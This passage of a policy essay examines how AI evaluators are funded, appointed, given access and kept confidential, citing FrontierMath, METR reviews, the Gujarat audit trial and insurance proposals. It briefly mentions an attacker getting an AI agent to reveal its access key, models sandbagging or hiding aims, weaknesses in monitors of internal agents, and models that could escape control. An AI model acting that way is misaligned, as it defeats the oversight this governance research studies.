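That came out in January 2025, after a contributor to the online forum LessWrong posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the discussion, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or the access until around the launch of o3, and that it had been a mistake not to negotiate harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu described a "hold-out set" that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing that set and could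 not vouch for the 25% score until it had tested the model independently.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, and would get only the statements for those 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. The current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

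The case does not show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate. Epoch later got different results for OpenAI's models than the company had, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers ordinary explanations, including more computing power and a different selection of problems.

Evidence from a later model is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the three lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions were held out. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the lower tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so the data are consistent with an advantage of up to about 25 percentage points from having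 the solutions. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have worked out the answers.

Access could also have helped OpenAI even if it never trained on the problems. Several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a developer with a private copy of a test can run it on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. A promise not to train on the problems does not rule this out. A company without a copy would have to ask Epoch for each score.

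The clearest failure was that Epoch's contract with OpenAI kept the public from learning that OpenAI already had the problems. Epoch had meant its secrecy rules to keep them away from AI companies. People who read about the 25% score in December could not take OpenAI's access into account, and some mathematicians lost the chance to refuse the work.

### Keeping secrets

Reviewers also have to keep secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. A finding can also be dangerous if it explains how to make a model help with an attack. More reviewers mean more chances of a leak, as a defender of the Singularity Institute argued in 2010.

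METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, and only those evaluating it can see its output. METR checks the background and references of new staff and trains them with mock questioning. The policy also covers leaks that are easy to overlook. For example, denying that METR has access to one company's model, or showing a meeting's name on a room-booking screen, can reveal which company METR is working with.

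METR published this in February 2026, and the next month an attacker got in through a researcher's personal server. METR (2026) later reported that a login check on the server had failed, and that the attacker asked an AI agent there to reveal its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR did not notice at first because its normal usage was high and it was not paying for the credits. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some output from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that nobody stole sensitive information in either incident, and it has since hired a head of security. Other evaluators may have had similar incidents and not published them, so METR's disclosure is weak evidence that it is less secure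 than they are.

The surest way to prevent a leak is to leave the material with the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, or use "clean rooms", isolated spaces where they can read documents but not copy them. Different auditors could see different parts of the evidence. Special hardware can let an auditor test a model while hiding the test from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Clean rooms also need a way to hide the auditor's questions from the developer.

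Vetting, like conflict-of-interest rules, further shrinks an already small pool of reviewers. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information, however skilled or honest they are.

### Secrecy and publication

A confidentiality agreement can protect technical details without giving the developer control over the reviewer's conclusions. METR's agreements for its February–March exercise came fairly close to this. The four companies saw a draft a week before publication and could redact their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report. Companies had that right under some earlier arrangements.

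Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but if a fifth company had left after a bad result, readers would not have known. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Requiring reviewers to report every withdrawal, and at least the subject of every redaction, would protect readers better and reveal few secrets.

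Confidentiality can also keep reviewers from giving informal warnings. METR tells its staff to base any comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about what companies can do. This prevents leaks, but it leaves some of the best-informed people outside the companies able to say little beyond what is in their official reports.

### Evaluators' published policies

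Leading evaluators have very different rules on funding. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge for their work. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, takes an intermediate position in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, as does Epoch AI in *Funders*.

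| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Control over findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' staff; accepts free use of models | Depends on the agreement; no company approval in the February–March 2026 exercise |
| Apollo Research | Asks for market-rate fees that do not depend on the result; takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results; redacts sensitive details |
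| Transluce | Allows paid evaluations if both sides disclose them; had done none at the policy's last update | Accepts no funding that gives a funder editorial control |
| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work from developers and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access | Looks for full editorial independence over publishable work when choosing partners |

METR has the strictest rule about money, but free use of models is worth a lot, as the $600,000 theft showed. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that it must compete with frontier laboratories for staff, so refusing their money makes it depend heavily on donors. Donors can have interests of their own, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

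Transluce at least lets readers see how large this problem might be. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. These donors have no editorial control, but Transluce would still have to consider its budget before publishing something that might hurt their employers.

Apollo does not let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. Such rules for individuals do not cover an organisation's own investments. Epoch puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. It could keep most of that benefit and avoid an obvious conflict of interest by not holding shares in the companies whose models it tests.

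## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

A reviewer with no shares in a developer, no friends there and no wish to work there may still need the developer's next contract. There are six main ways to appoint a reviewer. The developer gains from a lenient verdict under all six, but who else gains depends on the method.

| Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who gains from leniency, besides the developer | How the arrangement fails |
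|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | A reviewer who wants repeat business | Lenient reviewers win the most work |
| A regulator, case by case | The developer or the state | Officials who want the industry to grow | The regulator has favourites, or cannot recognise a good reviewer |
| Chance, from an approved list | The developer, at a fixed rate | A reviewer who takes a bribe or skimps on the work | The list is poor, or nobody checks the work |
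| An industry fund | Developers jointly | Other developers, if a bad verdict would hurt them all | Contributors influence the fund or stop paying |
| An insurer | The developer, through its premium | An insurer that wants customers now and expects claims much later | The insurer cannot estimate the losses, or could not pay them |
| A government body | Taxpayers | Politicians who have promised growth or military strength | The body lacks experts or gives in to pressure |

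### When the developer hires

Letting the developer hire the reviewer is convenient, because the developer can agree on access and confidentiality with a reviewer it already knows. It is also normal in auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The arrangement can produce lenient verdicts even if every reviewer is honest, because developers will give more work to reviewers whose methods happen to find fewer problems.

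Several American bills would license private reviewers of AI but typically let developers select and pay them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this would repeat the mistake made with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could look for the most favourable rating. Weil expects competition between AI reviewers to push them towards leniency in the same way. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private reviewers, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary review better than mandatory review.

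Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest payment did affect ratings. One examined how a single agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, so the agency had people who could do better. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

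Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while it audited the energy company's accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

After these failures, reforms still let companies choose and pay their reviewers. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies still hire them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. This gives an agency less reason to please a client with the current rating, but the agency still has a reason to please the client in order to be hired for the next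 one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party stops choosing its auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court, responding to the perceived failure of government inspections, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to hire private auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

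Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random and assigned each a random auditor it had to use, while the other 240 kept hiring their own. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

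Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from auditors changing their behavior, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

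The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of the change relative to the normal spread of readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research centre, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator penalised plants. It usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom when a plant was slightly over, so a slightly dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report.

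The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks could collect the fee and invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks.

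In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now assigns them, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. The plants pay a fixed fee.

### What would work for AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems probably applies to AI. It suggests that rules about reviewers' qualifications and personal ties cannot fully make up for a bad way of paying them. Random assignment and fixed fees would be easy to copy. If two of ten approved reviewers are lenient, a developer that can choose may have a lenient one every year, while under random assignment it would get one about one year in five. Random assignment would not make the reviewers any better, so the approved list would still need to be good.

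Assigning reviewers at random would require a long list of them. Forty-two audit firms took part in the Gujarat study in its first year, and they all made similar measurements. Far fewer organisations can review frontier AI, and an expert in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. A regulator could draw at random within each speciality, but if only two organisations could do a job, a developer might try to please both. Reviewers also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where starting with a new client is expensive, but a longer assignment also gives reviewers more time to become friendly with the developer's staff.

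Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model or confirm that a log is complete, but it couldn't go back ten days later and measure the risk of a catastrophe. Even if no catastrophe happens, METR's verdict that the risk from Anthropic's models was low could still have been wrong. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer would encourage them to guess what the other would say. Linking bonuses to results that someone can check, such as whether a reviewer finds flaws that the examiners planted, would be safer.

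Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants for the violations auditors found. It had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. A developer that can ignore a bad report has less reason to change its behaviour, even if the reviewer is honest.

There are too few frontier developers for a trial on the scale of Gujarat's, but researchers could run a cheaper trial on reviewers. They could give many reviewers the same flawed models and tell half of them, truthfully, that the developer will choose who gets the next contract. If that half reported fewer flaws, the method of appointment would be a likely cause.

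### Regulators, industry funds and government reviewers

A regulator that picks each reviewer can match the expert to the problem, which a random draw may not do. It can also pick a friend, or a reviewer who will not embarrass the government. Weil raises a more basic objection to relying on regulators to keep private reviewers honest. The reason to use private reviewers is that regulators lack expertise, but an agency able to second-guess the reviewers' technical judgements would already have much of that expertise. Weil's objection is only partly right, because an agency needs fewer experts to check a reviewer's record, or to test whether the reviewer finds a planted flaw, than to review every developer itself.

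Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. They model the fund on the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

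$10 million would pay for roughly 16 to 33 of the most basic audits at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate, so the sum seems adequate for a start. The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a particular reviewer, but developers share some interests. All of them might lose if a reviewer found that current methods could not control the next generation of models, and they could respond by cutting their contributions. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money and convene the founding members. The fund would be more independent if contributions were compulsory and outsiders held a majority on its board.

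Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to examine each covered developer directly. Officials would test models, inspect safety practices, and judge both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Accredited private reviewers might later supplement this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

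Officials do not need the developer's next contract, and they can have legal powers that private firms lack. But they may want a job in the industry, or work for a minister who has promised that it will grow. They can also be too strict, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed. Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought state inspections had failed, so public employment does not guarantee good inspection. Gujarat's experience better supports a mixed system, in which private reviewers collect evidence and a public body checks their work and punishes violations.

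### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and that insurers review them. An insurer that passes a dangerous developer may have to pay for the harm. It also has a reason to judge the risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. It could employ the same experts as any other reviewer, or hire an outside firm, which would then work for a client that wants an accurate answer. It could also keep inspecting the developer during the policy and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault.

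Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment would start fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure, so they want an honest certificate. But an AI model might attack a company that never bought it, so car insurance, which covers harm to other people, is a closer comparison. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

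Insurers already inspect some dangerous industries thoroughly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes American Nuclear Insurers, which has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, regularly inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on an engineering score.

Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. It would not have to judge which models were safe, but to choose a sensible minimum it would have to estimate how much harm a developer could do. The plan also depends on the courts. Weil and Arnold (2025) comment in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If a developer does not have to pay for the harm it causes, neither does its insurer, which then has little reason to inspect.

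### Missing loss data

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has a short record of them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG and two other insurers asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

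Those examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer that covered a developer could demand far more information, but would still have to interpret it. According to an article in Fortune (2026), there is no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety from one with mediocre safety. An insurer would therefore have the same difficulty finding competent reviewers as everyone else, though it would have a stronger reason to overcome it.

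Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any record of satellite losses existed, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more where they are uncertain, which would give developers a reason to be open. But Trout finds that insurers often leave a market when a risk is both new and catastrophic. No insurer would cover the first nuclear power plants, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 2001. In both cases the government had to intervene to get insurers to offer cover. If a law required developers to buy insurance and nobody would sell it, the law would amount to a ban.

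Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know it exists, even if its probability is uncertain. Dangers that nobody had considered have caused them ruinous losses, as when long lockdowns interrupted businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI probably poses both known dangers and ones that nobody has considered.

Weil and Trout also disagree about competition. Weil expects it to make prices accurate, at least for reasonably likely harms. Trout notes that insurers in a new market may deliberately charge too little, to win customers and collect loss data sooner. They may also neglect safety research, because once they have made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. Cyber insurance supports Trout's caution. CSIS reports that it took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security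 that would let them enforce better practice. Competition may eventually correct the price of coverage for frequent small losses, but an insurer could underprice coverage for a rare large loss for decades before finding out.

### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can lose no more than it has. Suppose it has $10 billion, and a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is about $1.01 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $20 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of the larger disaster would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would be a poor judge of whether the developer needed it.

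Weil accepts that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that many precautions prevent both small and large disasters. That is plausible for better security against model theft or stronger barriers around a test, but less so for precautions against a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do enormous damage, because such a model might produce few small claims.

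One way to raise the limit is to make developers share the largest losses, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how this could encourage AI companies to monitor one another and set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout also favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, and thinks creating it would take a carefully designed legal requirement. The developers would own their reviewer, an arrangement similar to the industry fund, but each would pay for the others' accidents and so would want its rivals inspected strictly. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. He works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

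*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes a catastrophe bond scheme in which investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the cash if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available even if the developer could no longer pay. But investors would want someone to assess the risk before they bought. If the developer chose and paid that assessor, the bonds would have the same weakness as the securities that rating agencies misjudged before 2008.

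Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers according to their risk. A government can pay far more than an insurer, but Trout acknowledges that it could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The prospect of paying for damage cannot motivate any reviewer to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody alive to pay.

### Choosing a panel

Companies also appoint panels of outsiders, who usually advise part-time and do not test models themselves. Google planned for the eight members of its short-lived 2019 advisory council to meet four times a year and publish summaries of their discussions. Google employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation.

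Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, conclude from the council's collapse that companies should be open about how they select board members and should give boards clear authority. The council failed before it could be too lenient or too strict, because many people did not accept Google's choice of members. A panel that only gives advice has little influence without that acceptance.

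*How to design an AI ethics board* recommends that a company should usually set up a committee with enough time and expertise to choose the board's first members. The board should then choose its own new members, so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Disagreement with a member's decisions should never be grounds for removal. Most existing boards have 10 to 20 members. Smaller boards reach agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more.

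Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members from varied backgrounds are more likely to notice unfamiliar risks. Senior people may be taken more seriously by managers, but they are harder to recruit, and junior staff often do the actual work. The paper also advises companies to consider each candidate's public reputation, because a very controversial member can put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility. Following this advice might have saved Google's council, but taken too far, it would also exclude outspoken critics of the industry, whose approval would be worth the most.

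These rules protect a board better after its creation than at the start. The company still appoints the committee that chooses the first members, and if those members are too friendly to the company, they can choose successors like themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, lets the public suggest members, but the board makes the final choice.

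Payment involves a similar compromise. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which buy much more of their time but also give them more to lose. Meta pays them through a trust, but it appoints the trustees. Low pay may have made it easier for most of Axon's board to resign over the company's plan for Taser drones. A firm that depends on a developer's fees to pay its staff would lose much more money by resigning in protest.

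A panel could also choose the technical reviewers. The paper suggests that an ethics board might commission an outside audit or a team to attack the model. If the board had its own budget and the developer could not dismiss its members, the developer would pay for the review without choosing the reviewer. The members would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a good reviewer and enough time to read the findings. Meeting twice a year would not give them enough time.

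## Developers who do not want to be inspected

A developer can refuse to let an evaluator in, even if she is the best in the field and works for an ethics board with its own budget. She could still test whatever the company sells and read whatever it publishes, but she could not find out how it trained the model, which test results it discarded, who can copy the weights, or whether it is already using a stronger model internally.

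Missing information of this kind can change a conclusion. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models, which only Anthropic could supply, made that argument very hard to defend.

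### What each level of access can support

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The model can do a certain thing; a safeguard fails | Whether the model can do more; what happens inside the company |
| Queries with safeguards off and the model's reasoning visible | A better estimate of what the model can do | Whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
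| White-box inspection | The model has, or probably lacks, a hidden aim of a kind that auditors know how to find | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Staff interviews | How people apply the rules in practice, and which records to ask for | Whether the answers are complete and true |
| Internal records | What the company tested, who approved a release, how it used its computers | Anything that nobody recorded or that someone removed |

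Black-box testing, like red-teaming, is better at proving danger than safety. It also reveals nothing about versions of the system other than the one tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off. Nobody could have discovered that by querying the public product.

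Still, outside evidence is sometimes better than the developer's. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had relied on a small staff survey with vague questions and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field. Outside evidence was useful here because the claim was about the limits of a model that many people were already using.

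White-box access helps most with claims about a model's aims and hidden abilities. The auditors who found a planted goal in a model could inspect its weights and training data, and the most useful remedy for sandbagging involves training the model further. The developer can allow such work without handing over a copy of the weights by running the reviewer's tests on its own machines. But even a reviewer who understood the weights perfectly could not learn from them how many people can download them.

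Reviewers need both interviews and records, because each is a check on the other. If an engineer mentions that a manager overruled a warning, the reviewer can ask for the messages from that week, which may show that the engineer misremembered. METR held about fifteen interviews during its eleven-week review and also had data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. If the developer chooses who talks and which files to open, the interviews and records may agree because both are incomplete. Brundage and colleagues think that only an audit at the highest of their four levels could rule out significant deception by the company, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

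The same reviewer can have very different access to the same developer within a year. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report on sabotage risk, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and had more than two dozen questions answered. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues, also at METR, had only the internal risk report, while other METR staff were already working inside the company on the project that led to the November assessment. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed Anthropic therefore can't tell what the review could have detected.

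### Refusal, delay and short tests

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given Britain's AI institute that access. Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement, and Nick Clegg of Meta objected to separate demands from every country. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so some of the early difficulty was probably practical. The agreement did not specify when access would begin or what it would include, so it was hard to tell whether anyone had broken it.

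A developer can also refuse part of a review. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the decision does not imply that the answer was embarrassing. The check would still have been valuable. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and computing records are the most direct way to verify such a claim.

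When a developer delays outside review, the public uses the system before any reviewer has reported on it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, saying it considered the first release experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international commitments. Google replied that it had kept them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. Both statements could be true even if the testers finished after people had started using the model.

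Some delay comes from careful work. METR published its last review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, but the report described models as they stood on 15 July, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They also want a new review after a major release or serious incident. A developer could then no longer cite a favourable verdict on a model it had replaced.

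Short testing periods weaken a verdict even if the reviewer has full access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

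Automation can save time on tests that people already know how to run, but it helps less with finding a flaw that nobody has thought of. If testers have a 10% chance of finding such a flaw each week, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three weeks and a 94% chance within six months. A developer that needs to release quickly could offer testers access to earlier versions of the model during training, so that they have most of their ideas before the final version exists.

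The developer also needs time to respond. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. Six days may be enough to add a filter, but if METR had found a fault in the model's training, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or ship the model with the fault.

### Selective disclosure

A developer that admits a reviewer can still decide what everyone else learns. Anthropic's public August risk report left out the examples that had lowered Jurkovic and colleagues' opinion of its monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission gave the public a more favorable picture of the monitoring, and readers learned this only because METR was able to say so.

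Wording can have a similar effect. The public version of the same report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

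Redactions do not always matter much. Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about the interim report, and details of an "assurance checklist", in which OpenAI confirmed facts that METR could not test from outside. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. In the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, however, the redactions removed the evidence that had most persuaded the reviewers. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating.

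A reader needs to know which conclusions depend on hidden evidence and whether that evidence was better or worse for the developer than the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would help if the regulators had staff who could interpret the report.

### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-release tests cannot cover a model the developer never releases. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, which it had no plans to sell. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest public model at the time. A model like this can write code for its successors, and if it got out of control, it could harm people who had never heard of it.

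Reviewers have begun to examine such models with the developers' consent. In its exercise in February and March 2026, METR had access to the four participating companies' most capable internal models. Bot Mutiny also describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several in the version OpenAI had used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

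In all these cases the developer told the reviewer that the model existed. A developer could instead leave its strongest model off the list, or move the work to another company or country. The reviewer could then judge every declared model accurately and learn nothing about the strongest one. She might notice that researchers produce code faster than they could with the declared models, or that the company buys far more computing power than its listed projects need. She would need records covering the whole organisation to pursue either clue.

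### What a refusal reveals

The "unraveling" argument about sellers who disclose nothing also applies to developers who refuse inspection. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate 1981 papers. Suppose each developer knows its own safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free. If they all refuse inspection, the public can only assume the average score, 50, so developers above 50 gain by letting inspectors in. The average among those still refusing then falls to 25, so developers above 25 gain by agreeing too. This repeats until the public assumes that a developer who refuses has a score of zero.

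The result depends on free proof. If inspection costs a developer c points, through leaked secrets and lost time, then a developer whose score t is exactly at the cut-off gets the same benefit from either choice:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

The right-hand side of the first equation is the average score of the developers that refuse. If the burden of inspection is equivalent to 15 points, every developer below 30 refuses, and the public should rate them all at 15. Refusal is still a bad sign, but the public can't tell a fairly careless developer from a reckless one. If the burden reaches 50 points, no developer accepts inspection, and the public learns nothing from a refusal.

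Secrecy can also have innocent reasons. Suppose proof is free again, but a share h of developers cannot admit inspectors whatever their score, perhaps because of a contract with an army. If the public cannot tell who they are, it should rate a refusal at

100 · √h / (1 + √h)

If one developer in four has an innocent reason to refuse inspection, the rating is 33 points, and every developer that would score less than 33 can refuse too and be mistaken for one of them. Even if only one in a hundred has such a reason, the rating rises from 0 to 9.

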